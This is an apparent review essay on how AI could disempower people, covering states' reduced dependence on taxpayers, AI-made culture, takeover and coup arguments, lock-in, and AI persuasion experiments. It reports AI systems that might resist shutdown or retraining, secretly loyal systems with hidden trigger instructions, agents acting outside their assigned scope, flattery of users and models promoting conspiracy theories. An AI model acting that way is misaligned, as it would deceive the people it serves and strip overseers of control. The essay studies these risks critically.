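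Evidence about particular workers is more direct but also limited. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues as showing that unemployment rose by 16% in early-career jobs exposed to AI and stayed level for experienced workers. The study actually measured a relative fall in employment, which may not have raised unemployment, because young people who don't get one kind of job may find another. None of these statistics measures influence. They show how income divides between work and ownership, which could be the same in a country whether its citizens had much power or little.

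### States that no longer need their taxpayers

Kulveit and colleagues consider three things that citizens provide to the state: tax revenue, the security forces and the people who run the legal system. In the example above, a 30% tax on all income would raise 30 units at first, 18 of them from workers. After the AI boom, it would raise 3,000 units, but workers would still contribute only 18. A government that had funded schools partly because educated workers pay more tax would lose that reason to fund them.

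The security forces may matter more than the money. Soldiers may have relatives among the protesters, and regimes have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot. A government with automated weapons wouldn't face that risk. Officials and judges can also refuse to carry out an illegal order or leak it to the press, and an AI system that replaced them might do neither. Automating these roles would also make a deliberate seizure of power easier.

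No state has yet run without human labour, so writers use countries that depend on oil revenue as a comparison. In 1970, the economist Hossein Mahdavy described "rentier states", which receive large payments from abroad and can therefore spend without taxing their own people. Later scholars summed up the political result as "no representation without taxation". In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea to AI, arguing that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have little reason to invest in people. They expect AI to be worse than oil, because oil runs out and still requires people to manage it.

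The evidence that oil wealth leads to dictatorship is weaker than this argument needs. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner review the many studies that link the two and find that these studies define and measure both in incompatible ways. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. Oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while they were major oil producers. Smith and Waldner conclude that any political curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, the effect disappears once Smith and Waldner correct for survivorship bias, which arises because the sample includes only the small Gulf states that survived.

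Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country had oil income of a little over $8,000 per person a year and a single autocrat who ruled for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

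Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's are generous because they face the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove that threat, so they put more hope in democracy. Their example of a country that escaped the resource curse is Norway. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, but Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. They cite research finding that countries with fairly high levels of democracy before an oil discovery avoided the political damage.

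This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would also meet AI with their institutions already in place. But Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and it still needs Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and tax collectors. Oil income makes a state less dependent on its people for taxes, while full automation could end its dependence on them altogether. The comparison is therefore evidence that governments with independent income don't have to neglect their people, but not of what they would do if they no longer needed people for anything. An early sign that governments were becoming less dependent on people would be a shift in who pays tax. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

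### Selection among AI-made ideas

Songs, slogans, customs and beliefs compete for attention, and people pass on some and forget others. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but Sahoo (2026) points out in *Memetic Capture* that a practice that ruins the communities that follow it tends to disappear with them. This has always limited harmful ideas, but it is a weak safeguard and works only while ideas need healthy human communities to carry them.

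According to Sahoo, AI could weaken people's influence over their culture in three ways. It can make the stories, images and music, choose which of them people see, and replace the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they think. A marketing system might write ten thousand versions of a message, test them all overnight and keep the one people forward most. This process selects for whatever spreads, even if no one intends the result. It can also test far more versions than human writers could produce, which leaves a society less time to learn what harms it.

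Sahoo's example is Sydney, a volatile and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users provoked it, journalists wrote about it, and their articles probably became training material for later models. Researchers then found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave similarly. Sahoo concludes that AI training, rather than people, spread this piece of culture, but people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney funny or alarming. The case shows that AI output can feed back into AI systems while humans still choose much of which output reaches them.

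Cultural loss may also be hard to notice. People know when they have lost a job, but if AI gradually changes what they want, they may feel that they are getting what they want. This possibility is serious but very difficult to test, because people could be content in either a healthy culture or a captured one. Printing and television also changed people's values, and most people don't regard the values they now hold as a loss. A claim of disempowerment therefore needs further evidence, such as a fall in the share of popular works that people make or select. Sahoo proposes an index of this kind.

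The three domains affect one another. Companies that earn most of the income can pay for lobbying and for media that make automation seem natural. A government that relies on their taxes has less reason to restrain them, and voters who get their news and companionship from AI products may not demand that it does. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this removes people's usual remedy of using one system to correct another, as when voters made governments limit factory working hours. The links could also work in people's favour, since a state that still responded to its citizens could slow automation or share its proceeds. Jedlička notes that accounts of a gradual loss of influence assume uninterrupted technological progress, which is doubtful if people resist.

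### From a small share to little influence

A small share of income doesn't by itself mean little influence. Retired people do hardly any paid work, yet politicians seek their support because they vote. A supreme court's budget is tiny compared with the economy its rulings can reshape. In the example above, workers with 0.6% of the income could still have nearly all the votes.

People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals, the rules and the person in charge, so delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment as Sienicki and Sienicki define it. But people can also keep formal authority after losing real influence. For example, a parliament might keep its right to reject a budget long after its members could no longer understand one.

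Votes count because officials, soldiers and police act on the result. Today, a government that wanted to ignore an election would need help from the citizens in these jobs, and enough of them might refuse. If machines did their work, the result would bind the government only if the machines obeyed the law rather than the ruler. Control of the administration and the security forces is therefore a better guide to people's influence than labour's share of income. A country could automate all its factories and offices and remain a democracy if people kept that control.

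Ownership is another possible protection. If every citizen held an equal share of the machines in the example, all 10,000 units would go to people, even if little of that income came from work. But ownership is very unequal and may become more so. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains that when there weren't enough workers to use all the hammers, hammers lost value and labor gained it. This limited how far the owners of hammers could pull ahead, but the limit disappears if hammers can swing themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital would not prevent disempowerment. An owner who can't judge what an AI manager is doing may collect dividends without directing how the capital is used.

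Governments could instead tax the gains and share them. Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing the tokens that AI companies sell at a percentage of their price, such as 10%. Countries would collect the tax where people use the AI, so those without data centres would get some revenue too. The tax would be harder to collect from people who run models on their own computers.

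*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses the example of oil to argue that capable states can turn concentrated profits into lasting public assets, but it warns that AI profits can probably move between countries much more easily than an oil field can. Competition may also keep taxes on those profits low, since a country that taxes AI heavily could fall behind one that doesn't. Even if governments do share the profits, the payments alone don't give people influence. Recipients who have nothing to withhold depend on the government's willingness to keep paying, so redistribution protects them only as long as they can vote out a government that stops.

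AI might also help people keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues consider AI delegates that faithfully represent individuals. A delegate could read every planning application in a town and object to some on behalf of a resident who would otherwise never have heard of them. Delegates could also keep up with institutions that move too fast for people. But residents would need to be able to tell whether their delegates were faithful, and a delegate that stopped to consult its owner might lose out to one that didn't.

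In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation, from primate groups to writing and bureaucracy. They argue that the next stage will be mixed groups of people and AI systems, and reject the picture of machines on one side and people on the other. They report that even a single reasoning model works partly by simulating a debate between several points of view. They want institutions in which AI systems check one another. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for bias.

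This is a good argument against expecting one all-powerful machine, but gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on one. Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in these groups to be non-biological, with billions of people among hundreds of billions of AI systems or more. They say humans will remain in the loop, but they don't show what would keep people there once people slowed the group down. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that mixed groups could be a stage in the loss of influence. People will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. A team that is faster and cheaper will win the contract even if its work reflects its members' values less well than their unaided work would.

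## How AI systems or a small group could take power

People could also lose their influence much faster if AI systems or a small group took it from them. AI systems with goals of their own might gain power and use it against human interests. Or a few people might use obedient AI systems in place of the officials, soldiers and staff whose cooperation rulers now need. An intelligence explosion would make both more likely, since it could quickly put one system or one company far ahead of everyone else.

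### The argument for an AI takeover

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, gives the bleakest version of the argument. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely behave as if it has goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI adds that governments could still prevent this, but its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if they don't act aggressively and soon.

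To support the first claim, MIRI cites the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Progress in laboratory science could be slower than in Go, which has fixed rules and instant results. Still, neither example suggests that human ability is a natural stopping point.

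The second claim is about behaviour, and doesn't require an AI system to have feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish plays to win and changes its plan whenever its opponent blocks it. MIRI argues that a system able to run a large engineering project would have to be just as persistent, because large projects keep going wrong. Such a system would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off or retraining it, since either would make its goal harder to reach. But this also depends on how far its goal extends. Stockfish does nothing to stop its user from closing the program, because its goal doesn't extend beyond the board.

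The third claim follows from how developers make AI systems. They train a system until it behaves well instead of writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured people who had many surviving children but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste kept people well fed until they invented junk food. A system with the wrong goals might also behave well while it was too weak to do otherwise, so tests on weak systems might reveal little about strong ones. The comparison with evolution is imperfect, because developers can inspect and correct a system in ways that natural selection could not. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) lists other ways the claim could fail. Even imperfect training might give AI systems a minimal respect for people, or firm limits on the means they will use.

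An intelligence explosion would make such errors harder to catch. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and expertise to find problems, and that a system with bad goals could corrupt the development of its successors. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* investigate 2026 incidents which show that AI agents will sometimes act well outside their assigned scope during security tests. The incidents do not show that AI agents have lasting goals of their own or could keep power once people noticed.

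Almost any large goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and control. People need the same resources, and they could also build a rival AI system. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal, which amounts to about two centuries of thinking every week.

Few researchers are as certain as MIRI, but many take the risk seriously. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that people would fail to control future AI and that this would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

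### Whether powerful AI would leave people powerless

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, asks why people would become powerless if AI systems became very powerful, a step that this argument often omits.

Whether people would lose power as AI systems gained it depends on the kind of power. Power-to is the ability to do many different things, and power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power-to, and so do the patients. However, one party can have power-over only if another is subject to it. The usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and energy help with almost any goal. These are forms of power-to, so the argument doesn't by itself show that people would lose whatever AI gained.

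Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement, the loss that would stop people being major actors, means that humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops. These losses don't always occur together. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, but AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and humanity has no say in nearly everything that happens.

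AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that both motives require abilities within a "Goldilocks zone". Systems that are too weak couldn't control people, while systems that are strong enough might not need human workers or be threatened by human opponents. AI will probably pass through this zone if it improves gradually, but might skip it if it improves in large jumps.

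Force might not be an AI system's best option. Countries often trade with weaker neighbours rather than attack them, because wars are expensive and uncertain. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, possibly with the help of other AI systems. MIRI replies that trade protects the weaker side only while it's worth more than conquest. It points out that people didn't keep trading with horses after they had cars. But horses couldn't organise, retaliate or find allies, so the comparison works only if AI systems have become far stronger than people.

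AI systems strong enough to ignore people could still harm them by taking resources. A system with the goal of acquiring as much energy as possible might take what people needed, whether or not they resisted. This route requires what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales, but it doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. A stock-trading system with the goal of making as much money as possible, forever, has a broadly scoped goal, while one that only has to judge a particular trade within the next minute does not and would gain little from controlling civilisation.

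Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become vastly more capable than people and have very broad goals, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. Companies have a commercial reason to build systems that can pursue long projects. But even a project that lasts months is much narrower than an unlimited goal, and no one has shown that building systems for such projects would give them unlimited goals.

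### Coups that need very few people

Under Bales's definition, humanity would not be disenfranchised if a single human dictator ruled the world, because a person would still be deciding humanity's future, even though everyone else would have lost their influence.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could let rulers and plotters do without people who might refuse an order. In the simplest, a head of government or a general would openly replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader.

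An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. Someone at an AI company might train a system to serve its customers normally until it received a certain instruction, and then obey that person. An army could buy the system, test it and use it for years without discovering this. Human conspiracies are hard to keep secret because each new member might talk, but every copy of an AI system could have the same hidden loyalty without anyone else learning of it.

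The third possibility is that a small group has exclusive access to advanced AI. If one company could run AI systems equivalent to millions of expert researchers, the few people who controlled them might have better strategists, hackers and weapons designers than any government. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a company with the most advanced technology could build an automated army from scratch.

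More generally, Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power, such as those between branches of government or between companies and the state, work only while no one can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A regulator can't do much about a company if the regulator's staff need a year to understand what the company did last week. Chan and colleagues also mention targeted persuasion of key officials and the possibility that a state could turn a small military lead into a decisive one.

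Whether a small lead would last depends partly on how growth works. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple example. Suppose one group is always one period ahead of another. With ordinary exponential growth, where output is e^t, the leader stays about 2.7 times as large. If growth itself accelerates, so that output is e^(t²), the ratio becomes

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader is then 2.7 times as large at the start, 20 times as large after one period and almost 150 times as large after two, although both groups follow the same growth path. Real economies may not grow like this, but the example shows how an accelerating loop could turn a head start of months into dominance.

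No one has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the argument that one could happen relies on reasoning about what has stopped earlier coups. It needs weaker assumptions than the argument for an AI takeover. Many people have wanted to rule a country, so the argument for a coup only has to assume that AI systems would be capable and obedient, not that they would seek power themselves.

Safety research that makes AI systems do what their owners want reduces the risk of an AI takeover, but it also gives a would-be dictator more reliable soldiers. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether or not the superintelligence escapes control, and that people who find rogue machines implausible have dismissed the wider risk too easily. A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points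 out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control them, so systems with goals of their own could keep that power for themselves.

### Why the result might be too much order

Dictatorships usually end, because rulers die, supporters defect, subjects rebel or foreign rivals win wars. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several technologies that could remove these causes of change and allow lock-in, in which a set of rulers, values or institutions becomes so fixed that later people can't change it.

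A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never faded. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries because people can copy the text exactly, but each generation still interprets it differently. A regime could also copy the AI system that interprets its founding text, so that the interpretation stayed the same. AI surveillance and reliable lie detection could identify dissenters before they organised. Governments might also use AI systems to enforce treaties that neither side could leave, even if both came to regret them. A world government would have no foreign rivals to replace it.

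Some of these tools also have good uses. Surveillance that finds dissidents could find people planning a biological attack or a coup, which is one reason a frightened public might accept it.

If lock-in succeeded, most people would lose their influence, but society would be extremely stable, which is nearly the opposite of collapse. Even AI systems that had taken over would have reason to maintain the infrastructure they ran on, whether or not they left any people alive. Collapse is more plausible if a takeover fails halfway, for example if two factions with automated forces fight over a country and neither wins. A locked-in regime might also ruin itself through an error that no one could correct.

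### What could stop a takeover

The most obvious obstacle to seizing power is that, if several companies and countries have similar AI systems, any group that tries will face rivals who are nearly as capable. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, although the followers might speed up too. Companies can also keep their best systems to themselves. If the threat comes from AI systems, having many of them protects people only if some side with humans, because, as Bales notes, AI systems might find it easier to cooperate with one another.

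Some new capabilities help defenders more than attackers. In computer security, AI can find and repair weaknesses as quickly as it can exploit them, so Chan and colleagues think the two sides might keep pace with each other. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus spreads by itself while someone has to manufacture and deliver each dose of a vaccine.

Physical limits would slow both kinds of takeover. An automated army needs factories, metals and fuel, and would be hard to build in secret. Chan and colleagues also think AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society time to respond. MIRI accepts that experiments would take time. But it expects a superintelligence to plan and simulate carefully, as designers of space probes do because real tests are slow and expensive, and to prefer tiny machines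 or engineered microbes that it could build and test quickly. These methods would shorten the delays by an unknown amount. They would be less useful to a human group, which would need to control large, visible things such as roads, ports and barracks to govern a country.

Legal safeguards could work against a coup if governments adopted them early enough. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law, publishing information about the systems governments use, and giving citizens and civil society AI tools to detect and challenge abuses. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems audited for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden instruction couldn't affect an entire army.

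Such rules can take years to establish, and a leader who already commanded loyal machines could ignore them. They therefore need to be in place while the people who would enforce them can still refuse a leader's orders. Regulation could also be misused. Chan and colleagues warn that if a power to slow AI research is badly designed, a government could use it to hold back every company except the one it favoured.

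## Whether people could still tell what is true

Legal safeguards against a takeover work only if people can tell that one is happening. Before a soldier refuses an order or a court blocks a decree, someone has to find out what the ruler or the AI system has done, and enough other people have to believe it. An intelligence explosion could make it harder to discover what happened and to convince others of it.

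MacAskill and Moorhouse expect epistemic disruption, but they think AI will probably improve reasoning overall. Others fear epistemic collapse, in which people no longer share any way to settle what is true. In a disrupted society, two neighbours might disagree about whether a vaccine works but accept that a large trial could settle the question. After a collapse, there would be no trial, court or newspaper that they both trusted.

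### Four kinds of damage

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe four ways AI could damage people's judgment, one of which is super-persuasion. Propagandists spend perhaps ten billion dollars a year and digital advertisers hundreds of billions, so there is plenty of money for better methods. AI could give anyone the equivalent of a large team of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers, even to promote an absurd claim.

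People might respond by distrusting arguments in general. This can be reasonable, as a standard rule of probability shows:

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × P(convincing argument if the claim is true) / P(convincing argument if the claim is false)

Suppose people can make a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Someone who gives a claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 80% after hearing a convincing case for it. But if AI can make a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones, the probability should stay at 50%. The listener is right to ignore such arguments, but then can't learn from the good ones. Forged videos cause a similar problem, because real videos are weaker evidence once people know how easy it is to fake one.

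A third danger is that AI could help harmful ideologies spread. The lie that Jews murdered Christians to use their blood in rituals lasted for centuries, and belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Sahoo, worry that AI could search for the ideas that spread best while the practical pressures that have limited harmful beliefs weaken.

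Finally, society might fail to act on important new truths. AI research might show, for example, that a common building material slowly damages the brain. Institutions are slow to change, and companies that sell the material would resist. People who had learned to distrust AI's arguments would have another reason to do nothing.

Super-persuasion and general distrust partly limit each other, since a person who ignores all arguments is hard to persuade. Simply adding the two dangers together would therefore overstate the total risk, although a society could still suffer from both if some people believed everything and others believed nothing.

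### The view from outside

Hutter (2012) suggests in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that people who aren't sped up themselves might be unable to see that anything intelligent is happening.

Hutter imagines a society of software minds running on faster and faster computers. Human outsiders could at first record its activity and study the recordings in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually they could measure only crude physical or statistical properties of the machines. Hutter argues this partly from information theory. A compression program shortens a file by removing whatever is predictable, so a perfectly compressed file has no patterns left and looks like random noise. An advanced software society would have good reasons to compress its information, so its messages might look like noise to anyone who couldn't decode them.

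The software minds might not notice an explosion either. If their thoughts and surroundings sped up by the same factor, their lives would feel the same and only the outside world would seem to slow down.

Hutter calls these scenarios caricatures, and they fit best if the software society interacts mostly with itself. If AI systems treated patients and ran factories, people could see the effects. A patient can tell that a treatment has cured her without knowing how it was discovered. The software minds could also explain themselves slowly, although Hutter expects this to work only briefly because a human brain can take in a limited amount. Hutter's argument is therefore a good reason to expect that people would become unable to follow how AI systems reached their decisions, but a weaker reason to expect that they couldn't judge the results.

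### The case for collapse

*Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, a 2025 essay that its author later revised, argues that the usual remedies for false beliefs would fail just when people needed them. One remedy is community notes on the social network X, which add context to misleading posts. According to the essay, the notes seem to work because users who disagree about the facts mostly agree about what counts as evidence. That agreement would probably not survive, the essay argues, if AI overturned basic assumptions about causality, consciousness or even logic. An AI forecaster could earn trust through a record of correct predictions, but people would have very little time to build one.

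The essay also predicts a new underclass of people who refuse technology that enhances their brains. They would have little or no say in the future, like children in a world run by adults they couldn't understand. A short piece of fiction describes one of them, a 45-year-old teacher called Sarah, two years into an intelligence explosion. Her enhanced sister sends her news that an AI system has checked for manipulation, but Sarah has no way to check the system. She gets a phone call offering advice about her divorce in a perfect imitation of her dead mother's voice. Her brother believes everything AI tells him, while her best friend believes none of it.

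The story describes what a collapse might feel like, but it isn't evidence that one would happen. The phone call is less of a problem than it seems, because Sarah knows that her mother is dead and only has to decide how seriously to take the advice. The news is a harder problem. The story's underclass could form only with brain enhancements that don't exist yet and would probably need slow trials on people. A milder version could form without them, since people with good AI advisers could leave behind those who had none or refused to use them.

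The author now calls much of the essay's language "overly dramatic" and not carefully reasoned enough. In the revised essay, the author is 70% confident that an epistemic collapse would occur if there were an intelligence explosion, but only 30% confident in the essay's specific arguments. The essay doesn't say what else supports the 70%, so readers have little reason to adopt that number, even though someone can reasonably be more confident in a conclusion than in any particular argument for it. In March 2026, the author added that some AI tools proposed by Forethought would probably prevent a collapse if society managed to introduce them, which the author called "a big if".

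A reader raises several good objections in a comment on the essay. Philosophers already disagree about causality and consciousness, which hardly matters to anyone trying to understand American politics. People are also freest to hold false beliefs when being wrong has little effect on them. They can be wrong about the age of the Earth all their lives, but they soon find out if they are wrong about which side of the road to drive on. One of the essay's own examples supports this. According to the essay, only about 41% of people accept evolution more than a century after Darwin, yet hospitals and courts still work in countries where many people reject it.

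Politics is an exception to the comment's argument. A driver with false beliefs about the road may get hurt, but a voter who misunderstands a law usually suffers no more from it than a voter who understands it. Millions of such mistakes could still put a terrible government in power.

### How AI could improve judgment

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful, partly because they think AI could improve fact-checking. Existing fact-checkers have limited influence because few people use or trust them. AI could add context to a false claim within seconds, point out subtle manipulation and discuss a complicated question for as long as the user wanted.

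Current systems still make basic mistakes. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a study as peer-reviewed without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. Better systems may stop making such mistakes, but people also have to believe their answers. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. Whether they found its answers credible depended mainly on their own characteristics, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus were more likely to find them credible. An AI fact-checker may therefore have the least influence on people who are misinformed.

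Forecasting could provide a better basis for trust because anyone can compare a prediction with what happened. If a system gives 1,000 events a 90% chance each, about 900 should occur. Forecasting also partly answers the essay's objection that records take time, since a system that made 500 predictions a week about the following week would have a record of 2,000 within about a month. However, success with next week's prices and election results would be weak evidence that the system was right about a policy's effects over thirty years. A dishonest system could also be accurate whenever people could check its answers and mislead them only when they couldn't.

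MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that users will prefer honest and reliable models, so competition will favour honesty. But the essay argues that people often choose what confirms their views, and that AI models already tend to flatter their users. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which the same false statement was repeated during a conversation. The share of replies that agreed with it ranged from 0.08% to 12.3%, depending on the model. Developers can evidently build models that hardly ever give in, but competition hasn't yet made all of them do so.

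### How well AI persuades

Super-persuasion is the easiest of the four dangers to test. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of methods would move them 15.9 points.

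The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Asking a model to use facts and evidence worked better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, never added more than one point.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a million times as much would add less than 10 points, which is a large effect but far from enough to control what people believe. The trend might not hold that far, and other changes in training can matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

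More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled people in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence,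 and AI increased it by 21 pence.

AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Participants were very bad at noticing false information. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it.

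### Whether the truth has an advantage

AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,044 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Some discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons for believing it, and the rest talked to the model about something else. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

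*Science* later issued an expression of concern about this paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the authors applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public data. The authors posted corrected data in September 2026 and say the results are essentially the same. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the finding in two independent experiments.

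Later work suggests that the method also works on new conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 789 Americans in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that it worked while the theories were still emerging. This matters because a false theory can do damage within weeks. In 2020, the claim that 5G masts spread the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks.

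Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with AI made them less confident in those claims, and those with the strongest beliefs changed the most. This is more encouraging than Wang's result, although people with the strongest beliefs also had the most room to change.

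AI can use the same ability to promote falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and then had an AI model argue for or against it. Over 90% of the theories were false. In the first three of four experiments, belief changed as follows on a scale from 0 to 100.

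| AI model | Participants | Change when AI argued for the theory | Change when AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the truth had no clear advantage on average. The standard model's safeguards made almost no difference, but one instruction to be accurate removed about two thirds of the harm. Some harm remained, perhaps because a model can mislead people with carefully chosen facts. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. These protections only work if the person running the model wants them, and someone who has a copy of a model can often remove them.

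Some other measures favored the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. When participants later learned that the AI had misled them and heard its false claims corrected, their belief in the theory fell below where it had started. Outside an experiment, no researcher would be there to tell them they had been misled or to correct the claims.

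One finding is evidence against the idea that users will choose honest models. Participants thought the model that promoted conspiracy theories was more collaborative and gave stronger arguments and more new information than the model that challenged those theories. In the first experiment, it also increased their trust in AI more than the other model did.

### From one opinion to a worldview

A worldview includes many connected beliefs, as well as habits of trusting some sources and not others. Someone could become much less sure that the moon landing was fake and still distrust scientists, vote the same way and get news from the same friends. The experiments mostly measured answers to one question, so they can't show that AI could replace a worldview. *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* itself calls for tests of whether AI can shift entire worldviews.

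Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking about one conspiracy theory also weakened belief in unrelated ones. However, a meta-analysis of different debunking methods found that they worked best on the specific beliefs they addressed. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, correcting myths about vaccines reduces conspiracy beliefs about vaccines but would probably do little to change beliefs about the government.

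The effects on political opinions also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from their later experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4.

The experiments also removed most of the competition that persuaders usually face, because participants were paid for their attention and nobody argued for the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long political conversations would be hard to arrange outside a survey, and that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

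This evidence makes it unlikely that today's AI could remake a person's beliefs in one conversation. The experiments couldn't test a superintelligence, and they didn't test what would happen if someone talked to the same AI companion every day for years. If each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points, twenty of them might add up to a large change, or the later ones might add almost nothing.

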